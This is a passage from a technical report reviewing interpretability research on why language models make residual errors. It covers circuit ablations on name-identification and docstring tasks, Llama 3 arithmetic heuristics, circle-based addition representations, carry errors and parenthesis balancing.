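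The model chose wrongly on 3,536 of 10,000 docstring prompts, so these errors are not rare. But each prompt has 13 wrong candidates, so it is more informative when the circuit and the model give the same wrong answer than it is with two names. The published docstring circuit, which has eight heads, reproduced 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors under mean ablation, despite a faithfulness of 1.017. When the ablation used values from other prompts instead of means, the gap shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell to 47.2%. Geng and colleagues tested a version of the circuit that also restricts which connections its heads may use, and it matched only 34.00% of the model's answers.

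The circuit that EAP-IG found for docstrings is an exception. It has 500 connections, and under mean ablation it reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. When the right answers were matched to the errors by margin, it reproduced only 56.7% of them. Chance is unlikely to produce that many identical wrong answers among so many candidates, so a partial circuit can contain much of what makes a model fail. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the rest of the model with learned constants instead, the same circuit reproduced about 90% of the right answers and 60.0% of the errors. How much the circuit seems to account for the errors therefore depends on what replaces the rest of the model.

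Replacement values can even introduce a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which published circuits depart furthest from their models. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the replacement values came from a single other prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit often answered "file" even though the prompt it was completing had no such argument. A circuit's mistakes under this kind of ablation may therefore come from the replacement values, which is a reason to give the mean-ablation results more weight.

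Zhang and colleagues also tested three language models on ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with an easy and a challenging part. They used EAP-IG to find circuits that kept between 0.1% and 50% of each model's connections. Google's Gemma 2 2B got 237 of the 586 challenging test questions wrong. A circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The model had gotten 38.4% of the questions used to find that circuit wrong, so a shortage of errors during the search cannot explain the gap.

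For Llama 3.1 8B on the challenging questions, the objection about close calls largely holds. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers with margins as narrow as the errors. For Gemma on the easy questions, circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the connections still reproduced a smaller share of errors than of right answers with similar margins, by 15.3 to 21.2 points.

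The ARC results are less direct evidence about rare errors than the IOI results. A model may choose a wrong option because it lacks the relevant fact, rather than because it executed a circuit badly or something unusual interrupted the circuit. The ablation may also have made errors easier to reproduce. It replaced values outside the circuit with values from the same question with numbers instead of letters as labels, and these could still carry information about which option the model preferred.

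Llama's subtraction errors are closer to the rare errors at issue here, since the model got 56 of 1,000 test problems wrong. Its subtraction circuits were almost perfectly faithful across sizes. But only 20 of the 56 errors could be paired with a right answer that had a similar margin, presumably because most right answers had much larger margins, and 20 pairs are too few for a firm comparison. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the model made only seven errors on the test problems. With so few, one error more or less would have changed error agreement by 14 points.

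### Giving errors more weight in the search

If automated searches overlook errors because there are so few, giving errors more weight might help. In a separate experiment with ACDC on IOI, Zhang and colleagues made errors account for half of the quantity that the search minimised. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct prompts. On 100,000 prompts with the usual error rate, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors but give about 7,600 more wrong names where the model is right. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts, which also included more distinct errors, had a similar result (44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts).

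Gains like these should be compared with a cruder method, because on IOI anything that makes a circuit favour the subject will raise error agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ablating with averages taken from error prompts increased the agreement, but adding a constant to the subject's logit reproduced at least as many errors while losing about as many right answers. They also adjusted circuits to make errors at the model's overall rate, and those circuits did not consistently make errors on the same prompts as the model.

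A constant correction worked better on the challenging science questions with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Adding a fitted constant to each answer label's logit raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% on 169 held-out questions, and agreement on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. Part of what that circuit had lost behaved like a fixed preference for certain labels. If the model's own preference comes from outside the circuit, it would count as a simple competing mechanism. But the correction changed only the output, so it doesn't show where in the model the preference arises.

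### Restoring head outputs that the circuit omits

Zhang and colleagues looked for what the IOI circuit lacks by adding parts of the model back to it. The published circuit keeps each head's real output at only one position in the sentence, and ablation replaces its output everywhere else with an average. Head 0.10, for example, keeps its real output only at the second mention of the subject. Each possible addition therefore paired a head with a rule for where to keep its real output, such as "at the right name" or "at the last word". The 144 heads and 25 position rules gave 3,600 pairs, and excluding the 26 already in the circuit left 3,574 possible additions.

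Starting from the published circuit, they used gradients to pick out promising additions. They then ran the top four singly and in pairs, along with larger groups, on 42,584 training prompts that included 463 errors. After each round they kept the proposal with the highest score:

J(C) = A_err(C) − 8 × max(0, A_ok(C₀) − A_ok(C) − 0.005) − λ × P(C)

C₀ is the published circuit, P(C) is the average number of head outputs added per prompt, and λ sets the penalty for size. A loss of up to half a percentage point of agreement on correct prompts carries no penalty. Each further point lost offsets eight points of agreement on errors. The researchers then pruned the result on 17,416 validation prompts with different pairs of names, leaving 63 added rules.

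They froze this extended circuit and tested it on another 26,000 prompts, of which the full model got 225 wrong:

| Version of the published circuit | Model errors reproduced |
|---|---|
| As published | 14.2% |
| With a constant bias towards the subject's name | 20.4% |
| With random additions of matching structure | 17.3% to 41.3%, median 29.3% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.1% |

The selected additions raised the number of reproduced errors from 32 to 169, but lowered agreement on correct prompts from 99.34% to 98.93%, a net loss of 106 prompts. The constant bias, which the researchers set to lower agreement by the same amount, reproduced far fewer errors, so a general bias towards the subject explains little of the improvement.

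The random additions are a more demanding comparison. Their median is twice the published circuit's figure, so restoring almost any such set of heads brings back some errors. This is expected, because a circuit with every head restored would be the full model and reproduce all of them. But even the best random set fell 34 points short of the selected one, so the 63 rules carry much more of the relevant information than their number alone would explain.

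The selection did not depend entirely on mean ablation either. With replacement values taken from other prompts instead of means, the additions raised error agreement from 40.89% to 60.89% and agreement on correct prompts from 91.41% to 97.67%. Additions that only weakened the circuit or biased it toward the subject would not have improved both.

The loss in right answers is harder to estimate. On a further 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 points, more than the half point that the selection was supposed to allow. The extended circuit also still predicts too many errors. The reported percentages imply that it gives the subject's name on about 276 of the prompts that the model gets right, in addition to the 169 that the model gets wrong. So about 38% of its wrong names are also the model's, compared with about 16% for the published circuit.

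### How "bone" leads to "Courtney"

The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the published circuit had missed, and Zhang and colleagues used these errors to trace what the additions change. One occurs on the hospital prompt, in which Courtney gives a bone to Sara. In the published circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from "Courtney", and the circuit outputs "Sara".

Restoring the omitted outputs adds heads that pick up information at the word "bone". This information can change how the S-Inhibition Heads, at the end of the sentence, read what the network stored at the second "Courtney". It cannot change what was stored there, because "bone" comes after that name and attention heads cannot use later words. The S-Inhibition Heads then send a different signal to the Name Movers, whose queries match "Courtney" better than before, so the Name Movers copy "Courtney"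 in the way they would normally copy "Sara".

To check this, the researchers calculated the difference between the extended and published circuits in the part of the S-Inhibition Heads' output that comes from attending to the second "Courtney". They inserted only that difference into the Name Movers' queries in the published circuit, leaving the Name Movers' keys and values unchanged. On 120 of the 137 prompts, the published circuit then gave the same wrong name as the model. The error can therefore occur without a malfunction in the heads that write the answer and without an additional head promoting "Courtney".

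Wang and colleagues deliberately reversed these signals, whereas the new result concerns prompts that nobody altered to mislead the heads. It still comes from a circuit in which averages replace many of the other heads. It therefore shows that the altered signal is enough to cause the error in that setting, but the intact model may contain other influences that favor or oppose the error.

To test the role of the object more directly, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of each prompt in which the object was a snack and recorded the information the added heads read at that word. They then ran the extended circuit on the original prompt, substituting the recorded information for what those heads would normally read at the object and leaving their attention weights unchanged. The circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

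They repeated the substitution but held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs at their earlier values, and 68 of the 107 repairs disappeared. In those 68 cases, the object had caused the error by altering the S-Inhibition signal. The other 39 repairs survived, so information about the object must also reach the answer by routes that bypass those heads, and one of these routes could be a small competing mechanism. The object did not decide the outcome on the remaining 30 prompts.

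In all 137 prompts, the parts of the sentence had combined to give the wrong name, which happens less than 1% of the time. Replacing one influential part with another would usually move the margin back towards its ordinary, positive value. The 107 repairs therefore show that the object matters to these errors, but not that "bone" is misleading in general or that "snack" is especially safe. Zhang and colleagues also say they do not know which property of the object is responsible.

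Other work supports the view that the object matters. The algorithm proposed for IOI does not use the object, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the published circuit's largest departures from the model varied considerably with the object and the place. Prompts with a kiss or a necklace were among the worst. A later audit of GPT-2 small by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many more failed completions when the object was "the keys".

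In the examples that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, however, the circuit is wrong and the full model is right. On a prompt in which Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, the full model ranks "Stephen" above "Jacob", while the circuit ranks "Jacob" far above "Stephen". This happened even when the replacement values came from a prompt with the same object and place. Some signals from outside the circuit therefore help the full model get the right answer, so not everything the circuit omits is interference.

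### Keys at the right name

Besides the object, a poor key can cause errors by making the right name hard for the Name Movers to find, even if their queries are normal. Where the right name stands, the 63 additions restore the outputs of heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10, all in the first layer. Together with the MLPs that process them, these outputs change the keys that later heads use there.

When Zhang and colleagues moved the changed keys at the correct name into the published circuit, it reproduced the model's error on 35 of the 137 prompts. Moving keys from either mention of the subject, or from all the remaining positions, reproduced none of the errors. In their example, the model chooses "Vanessa" instead of the correct answer, "Katie". The changed keys made a Name Mover retrieve "Katie" less strongly and a Negative Name Mover retrieve it more strongly, and both changes favored "Vanessa".

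In the hospital prompt, the corresponding place would be "Sara". The heads there can attend only to "Then", a comma and "Sara" itself, so their outputs contain no information about Courtney or the bone. When the right name comes first, a bad key can reflect only that name and the words before it. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small makes many of its errors with particular names, though nobody has shown that changed keys explain this pattern.

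Wang and colleagues concentrated on the Name Movers' queries because they expected the keys at the right name to contain little information about the task. They may well be right, but even if a key contains no information about who gives what to whom, it can still vary enough between names to affect which name the Name Movers copy.

Changed queries were enough for 120 errors and changed keys for 35. These counts add up to 155 across 137 prompts, so at least 18 errors could arise by either route alone.

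### Misleading input, a rival or noise

Corrupted input to the Name Movers explains the traced errors better than a separate competing mechanism does. On most of the newly reproduced errors, a changed signal into the existing Name Movers was enough to make them output the wrong name. A competing mechanism would have to support "Courtney" through its own path, which could explain at most some of the cases in which the repair bypassed the S-Inhibition Heads.

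This result covers only some of the errors, though, because the researchers studied prompts on which their extension had succeeded, and they had selected the extension for reproducing errors. Of all 225 errors in the test set, the altered S-Inhibition signal was enough to account for 120 (53%). Another 56 (about a quarter) remained unexplained even with all 63 additions. These could have causes that the search missed, including changes in how the circuit works with the MLPs or mechanisms spread over many more heads.

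The 32 errors that the published circuit reproduced without any additions are the best candidates for imperfect execution, because its 26 heads gave the wrong name while the other heads contributed only averages. But using averages means that the circuit's components receive inputs they would never receive in the intact model, so they may behave differently. Geng and colleagues call this effect *context distortion*. Some of the 32 errors could therefore be caused by the ablation and match the model's errors only by coincidence.

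Their experiments show how strong this effect can be. They chose 100 pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the more faithful circuit was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals to both circuits, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. This reversed the wrong ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough. The 96% does not apply to circuits in general, because they had chosen pairs with clear and persistent misrankings. The study also did not examine errors separately.

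Geng and colleagues suggest distinguishing the computation a circuit performs from the context it needs, and testing whether the sources of that context belong in the circuit. In IOI, five first-layer heads change the keys. Two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the published circuit, but only at the second mention of the subject. If the circuit also included their outputs at the right name, the errors that arise there would count as flaws in its execution.

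Noise is harder to rule out than a competing mechanism. Most of the traced errors pass through the S-Inhibition Heads, but this is weak evidence that they share a cause. Those heads largely determine which name the Name Movers copy, so deviations with many unrelated origins would tend to pass through them too. The effect of the object is better evidence of structure, because replacing that word usually repairs the error. It remains to be tested whether "bone" lowers the margin by a similar amount for other names and places. If it does, part of the error follows a rule that somebody could write down. If its effect reverses from one pair of names to the next, the misleading signal is noise in the sense used here, even though its path through the network is known.

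## Wrong answers in Llama 3's arithmetic

In arithmetic, unlike on the IOI task, the wrong answer is a clue to what caused the error. Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on problems with both operands between 0 and 300 and measured accuracies of 97% on addition, 96% on subtraction, 92% on division and 84% on multiplication.

Some researchers attribute Llama 3's arithmetic performance to a bag of heuristics rather than a single algorithm. Others have found more orderly computations in language models. The reported patterns of wrong answers vary between models and tasks.

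### How small boosts add up to 158

Llama 3 represents each number from 0 to 999 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer to "226 - 68 =" in a single step. It cannot write down the units digit first and then borrow from the tens.

The computation starts at the operands, where neurons in the first MLP respond to properties of each number, such as being above 100 or ending in 8. Attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign, which is the last position. Three heads do this for every operator. Head 16.21 reads the first operand, head 2.2 reads the operator and head 15.13 reads the second operand. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads for high faithfulness, while multiplication needs 20.

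The MLPs at the equals sign then compute the answer. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal vectors, and these recovered the answer accurately only at this position and only from layer 16 onwards. Many neurons in these later layers follow recognisable rules. Some respond when the result lies in a certain range, others when an operand or the result has a particular remainder or digit. In subtraction, one neuron responds when the two operands are equal and raises the logit of 0. Another responds when the result is divisible by 8, and the numbers whose logits it raises most include 192, 384 and 288.

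The following tally, with invented numbers, shows how such rules could produce 158 although none of them computes it:

| Rule that applies to "226 - 68 =" | Support for 158 | Support for 168 | Support for 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Tens digit of the result is 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Result is even | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
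| **Total** | **3.5** | **2.9** | **1.6** |

The model answers 158, whose total is 0.6 higher than the total for 168. If the tens-digit neuron had responded weakly and added only 0.2, the total for 158 would have been 2.8, and the model would have answered 168.

That error also depends on the range rule, which raises 168 slightly more than 158. Real neurons can be uneven in this way. For instance, one that responds to sums between 240 and 270 raises 254 and 255 the most. If every rule raised all the numbers it covers equally, 158 could at worst tie with another number, because it satisfies all four rules. A weak rule can shrink the right answer's lead, but an error also requires something that raises a wrong answer more than the right one.

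### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last 16 layers by how much the answer changed when they patched each one. For each operator, they could reproduce most of the model's performance by keeping only the top 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replacing the others with averages.

They then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that each candidate rule covers. If at least 60% of the prompts coincided, they assigned the rule to the neuron. This procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. The researchers had derived the types of rule from the neurons' activity, so the 91% mainly shows that their list is broad. Ablation is needed to test whether the rules produce the answers.

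In one experiment, setting all the neurons of one rule to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them, and because neurons do not respond to every prompt that their rule covers.

In another experiment, they chose the neurons to remove for each prompt individually. Removing neurons whose rules applied to the prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number whose rules did not. They repeated this on Pythia-6.9B, an older model with public snapshots from its training. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every snapshot they tested, from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

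Pythia is therefore unlikely to have a separate mechanism that could produce right answers without these neurons. But all of these experiments started from prompts that the models answered correctly. They could not detect a mechanism that only promotes wrong numbers, because removing it could not make a right answer wrong.

### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

To find out why the rules sometimes fail, Nikankin and colleagues sampled 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B had completed correctly and 50 it had completed incorrectly. They considered whether too few rules applied to the failed prompts, or whether the rules that applied gave the right answer too little support.

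They first counted the neurons whose rules covered each prompt. On average, the failed prompts had more such neurons, the opposite of what we would expect if missing rules caused the errors. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer, based on how strongly each neuron responded to the prompt and how much its output favours the right number. On average, this total was slightly lower on the failed prompts.

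A neuron can count as relevant and still contribute little. A rule such as "the first operand is even" covers 226, but a neuron that follows this rule on most prompts may not respond to "226 - 68 =". Or it may respond but raise the answer 158 by less than it raises other even numbers. Either fault would lower the total without reducing the number of applicable rules.

The invented tally shows how this differs from a missing rule and from a rival:

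| Change to the tally | Support for 158 | Support for 168 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Tens-digit neuron responds weakly | 2.8 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| No neuron for the tens digit | 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| A further neuron adds 0.7 to 168 | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.1 |

The neuron count is evidence against the third row. The lower total for the right answer fits the second row better than the fourth, in which the right answer has its usual support and still loses. So the analysis suggests a weak sum, in which the same kinds of rules apply but together give the right answer too little support.

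The evidence for this is weak. With 50 prompts in each group, two averages have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and Nikankin and colleagues call the difference slight. The mix of problems could also contribute. Llama 3 fails more often on multiplication than on addition, so if the samples pooled the operators, multiplication would make up a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and some of the difference might reflect how the rules for multiplication work in general.

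A more important gap is that the analysis measured support only for the right answer, whereas an error depends on the margin between that answer's logit and the others. If the right answer's logit drops slightly but every other logit drops by the same amount, the model still answers correctly. To rule out a competing mechanism, someone would have to add up the support for the wrong number the model gave.

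The search for neurons could also have missed such a mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues selected heads and neurons using only correctly answered prompts, so a neuron that matters mainly when the model fails was unlikely to be included. The labels for neurons that promote answers directly also depend on how much each neuron promotes the right answer, so a neuron that regularly promoted a number ten too high would be hard to recognise by this method.

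The analysis also didn't intervene on the failed prompts. A direct test would be to raise the weak neurons to their usual level and check whether the right answer returned. Rai and colleagues, who studied closing parentheses, have improved arithmetic by reweighting components, but that could help whether the useful components were weak or others were unusually strong. The comparison of Llama's subtraction errors with those of its circuits is also inconclusive because it used only 20 matched pairs.

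### Numbers on circles and errors of ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly computation. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number by its size and by its positions on several circles, like the hands of several clocks. For a number a, they model the internal vector as a fitted matrix times

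B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where each period T has its own cosine and sine. The hand on the circle with period 10 returns to the same place every ten numbers, so it shows the last digit. The circle with period 2 shows whether the number is even, and the circle with period 100 shows roughly where it lies between 0 and 99.

To add 36 and 59, the model would turn each hand from its position for 36 by the angle for 59, to the position for 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both operands to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing internal vectors with the values their formula predicts. At some layers, their nine-number description of the sum restored the right answer better than a generic summary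 with 27 numbers. They could not find the step that combines the two operands' angles, although they suspect it uses the standard identities for the cosine and sine of a sum.

If this account is right, some errors should be much easier to make than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model scores each candidate by how well its four hands match those of the true sum, with equal weight for each circle. A candidate that differs from the true sum by d then scores

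score(d) = cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)

| Difference from the true sum | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 3.31 |

A number that is off by 10 matches the correct answer exactly on three circles and nearly on the fourth. A disturbance of about 0.2 could therefore make the model answer 85 or 105 instead of 95, while an answer of 94 or 96 would require a disturbance of nearly 3. In a real model the circles have different weights, and the representation of size also helps to separate 85 from 95, but errors of 10 should still be the most common.

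Errors of exactly ten are the most common among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers. The model answered 19.5% of the sums incorrectly, and more than half of those answers were numbers. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected forgotten carries as the explanation, although a forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low. Forgotten carries would make these errors more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as 6 and 9 do, but they found no significant excess of such sums. This result doesn't rule out occasional missed carries. They suspect that the model goes wrong when it converts its representation of the sum into logits. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and below the right answer also have high logits. The logits also tend to decline for larger numbers, which would explain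 why answers are more often ten too low than ten too high.

This decline resembles a weak competing mechanism, because it favours smaller numbers whatever the operands are. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw it in the final logits but did not trace its source. The rest of their explanation is closer to imperfect execution, in which the model computes the sum but outputs a nearby number. Their patching experiments did not test this explanation because, like those of Nikankin and colleagues, they used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

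How far the result applies to Llama is also uncertain. Their description of the sum fit Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses modified algorithms. They analysed only GPT-J's errors, and GPT-J, which fails on one sum in five, may go wrong for different reasons than Llama, which fails on one in fifty.

The circles and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 also responds to one position on the circle with period 10. The accounts differ on whether the model first forms a representation of the sum, which later layers use, or whether separate rules promote answers directly. If the model does form such a representation, it could be slightly wrong before any neuron promotes an answer. On a failed prompt, one could replace the model's representation of the sum with an accurate one. If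 the model then answered correctly, the fault would lie before that point; otherwise, it would lie in the conversion to logits.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives further evidence that models represent numbers on circles. It describes a part of a model that solves a small addition problem for each circle in parallel. For 6 + 8, this part computes the sum's remainder as 0 for period 2, 4 for period 5 and 4 for period 10. Even so, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

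### A rough size and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They replaced the model's neurons with more readable features and traced how these influenced one another. On "36+59", one path estimates the size of the result. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

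The two paths could produce different errors. Suppose the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its rough estimate. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85, which is wrong even though its last digit is correct. A fault in the last-digit path would instead produce an answer of about the right size with the wrong last digit, such as 93 or 98.

The researchers deliberately produced an error of the second kind. In a journal citation whose year the model normally completes as 1995, they replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. The model then predicted 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. So a wrong signal in the last-digit path is enough to change the last digit without changing the rest of the number.

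The model answers all of their worked addition examples correctly, so the examples do not show which path fails when it errs on its own. They also caution that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. If GPT-J works in a similar way, its frequent answers that are off by ten suggest that its estimate of the sum's size is wrong more often than its last digit.

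Asking the model how it got an answer would not help to diagnose such errors. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which does not match the paths they had traced inside the model.

### Carries in longer sums

Many newer models write numbers digit by digit, starting from the left, so they have to allow for a carry before they have written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that for each digit the model estimates a *carry potential*:

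Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential Φ at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

In their model of errors, the network's estimate of the potential Φ is off by an amount ε, which is normally distributed around zero. Suppose ε has a standard deviation of 0.1, an invented value. If Φ were 1.51, the estimate would almost never cross a whole number. But in 123 + 392 + 184, Φ is 1.99, and the estimate would exceed 2 on about 46% of such problems, leading the network to write 799 instead of 699.

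As they expected, Wen and colleagues found that mistakes were common when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare elsewhere, and that wrong digits were usually off by one. The internal vectors behind wrong digits tended to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits. Probes could often decode both the right digit and the model's wrong one from the same vector. A correction that compared the column sum and carry potential decoded from these vectors also fixed some errors.

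Of the studies discussed here, this one makes the most specific case for imperfect execution in arithmetic, because it identifies a quantity within the computation, a threshold and the size of the resulting mistake. But errors near whole numbers could have another cause. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of addition in frontier models, reports that Baeumel and colleagues attribute similar errors in smaller models to a failure to anticipate carries that cascade through several columns. A model that took only the next column into account would compute that the tens add up to 19 but not whether the units push the total to 20. It would make systematic mistakes in the same places even without noise.

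Varying the units digits while the tens digits sum to 19 could distinguish the two explanations. In sums of three numbers, the potential then ranges from 1.90 to 2.17. If noise causes the errors, they should become more frequent as the potential approaches 2 from either side. A rule that ignores the units would always choose the same carry, so it would get every problem on one side of 2 wrong and every problem on the other side right.

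Longer numbers can also cause a different kind of error. *AI-rithmetic* reports that the accuracy of GPT models rises and falls periodically as numbers get longer, and links this to tokens that contain several digits. Grouping digits into tokens can lead a model to misalign the two numbers and combine digits from different columns. If the later layers add those digits normally, the error comes from corrupted input.

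Even the main circuit may change with the length of the numbers. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) patched attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 2B on all 64 combinations of one- to eight-digit operands. The most influential heads differed between three groups of problems: those with operands of equal length, those with one single-digit operand, and the rest. For the third group, the model appeared to use heads from the other two. The researchers suggest that this switching contributes to poor performance, but they did not trace individual errors to it. If they are right, a model might sometimes fail because heads suited to one kind of problem interfere with another kind, which would be competition between mechanisms. Raju and Netrapalli also found some evidence that models use inconsistent algorithms for arithmetic, although they attribute errors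 mainly to imprecise attention.

### Multiplication errors that stay even or odd

The carry model does not extend easily to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products. On products of two-digit numbers, the noise model predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates less accurately than a constant rate would have.

When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random wrong digits would match in 44.4% of cases, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, as expected from faulty carries, though these columns had less data.

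Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model preserves whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than the digit itself. That fits either a representation with a separate circle for period 2 or a bag of heuristics in which the rules for even and odd numbers are especially reliable. In both cases, the mistakes have structure because parts of the computation still work, so the structure doesn't require a competing mechanism that promotes a particular wrong digit.

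Nobody has explained why the pattern varies between models. It was weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, even though that model was more accurate overall. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such preference, but they answered only 25.0% and 28.8% of the products correctly, so many of their answers may have been close to guesses. Qwen3.5-2B itself answered only 56.4% correctly. These are frequent errors on a hard task, and a reliable model's rare errors may not follow the same pattern. The study examined only outputs and left interventions inside the models to future work.

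### Why a model may not notice its mistake

A model that could check its sums would correct some of these errors before anyone saw them. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small language models judge worked solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16". It found that the models rely heavily on *consistency heads*, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the numbers in the text.

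Such a comparison can detect an error in a solution where the calculation gives 13 but the final answer is that Jane has 16 apples. It is much less useful if 16 appears in both places. To find that error, the model would have to compare 16 with its own result for 5 + 8, but it computes most of that result in higher layers, after the check in the middle layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added information from higher layers back into lower ones, the models detected errors much better.

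The researchers wrote the errors in this experiment into the text, in sums of single digits. The models could often compute the right answer, so later layers already held the information that the check needed. After a model makes a residual error of its own, those layers may favour the wrong number again, and feeding their output to the check might then confirm the mistake.

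## Reliable and unreliable components in balancing parentheses

No one has added up the support for wrong answers in Llama 3's arithmetic, so it remains hard to tell whether its errors come from weak rules for the right answer or strong support for wrong ones. Rai and colleagues measured support for both right and wrong answers on a simpler task, closing parentheses in Python code. They argue that models fail on this task because the components that favour wrong answers outweigh those that favour the right one.

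### Closing one to four parentheses

A typical prompt is the comment "#print the string 454" followed by the unfinished line "print(str(str(454". Three parentheses are open, so the model should close three. Rai and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to models with about 7 billion. All seven have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the whole answer is one token. A model could also write "))" and then ")", but models that began this way hardly ever succeeded.

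For each number of closing parentheses, the researchers generated 350 prompts for choosing components, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing. Every model got at least 99% right when the line needed one or two. Accuracy on longer answers varied widely:

| Model | Three needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
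| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Many of these failures are too frequent to be residual errors. GPT-2 XL never closes three parentheses correctly, although the smaller GPT-2 Medium usually does. CodeLlama fails on 13% of the prompts that need four, which is closer to the rare errors this report covers. Those prompts differ only in the number to be printed, so that number must determine whether CodeLlama fails, even though it doesn't affect the correct answer. Unless someone finds a rule that links the number to the error, these failures count as noise.

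Newer models make mistakes on similar tasks. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, could tell if strings of parentheses were balanced. The model judged every string of up to 10 characters correctly but called an 11-character string balanced, although balanced strings always have even length. Sato examined only the model's answers, so the cause may differ from the one in smaller models.

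### Reading an answer off one component

Rai and colleagues multiply the output of each attention head and neuron at the last position by the matrix that produces the logits, a technique called the *logit lens*. This gives each component's own score for every token. They count a component as correct on a prompt if it scores the right token at least as high as each of the other three closing tokens.

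They count a component as part of a *sound mechanism* if it reaches 70% accuracy for more than one number of closing parentheses, and as part of a *faulty mechanism* otherwise. Requiring more than one number excludes a head that supports "))" on every prompt, which would score 100% when the line needs two and 0% otherwise, without counting anything.

Few components reach 70%. Depending on the model, 10 to 38 heads reach it for exactly one number, and only one to seven reach it for two or more. Hundreds of neurons reach it for one number, but no model has more than six that reach it for two.

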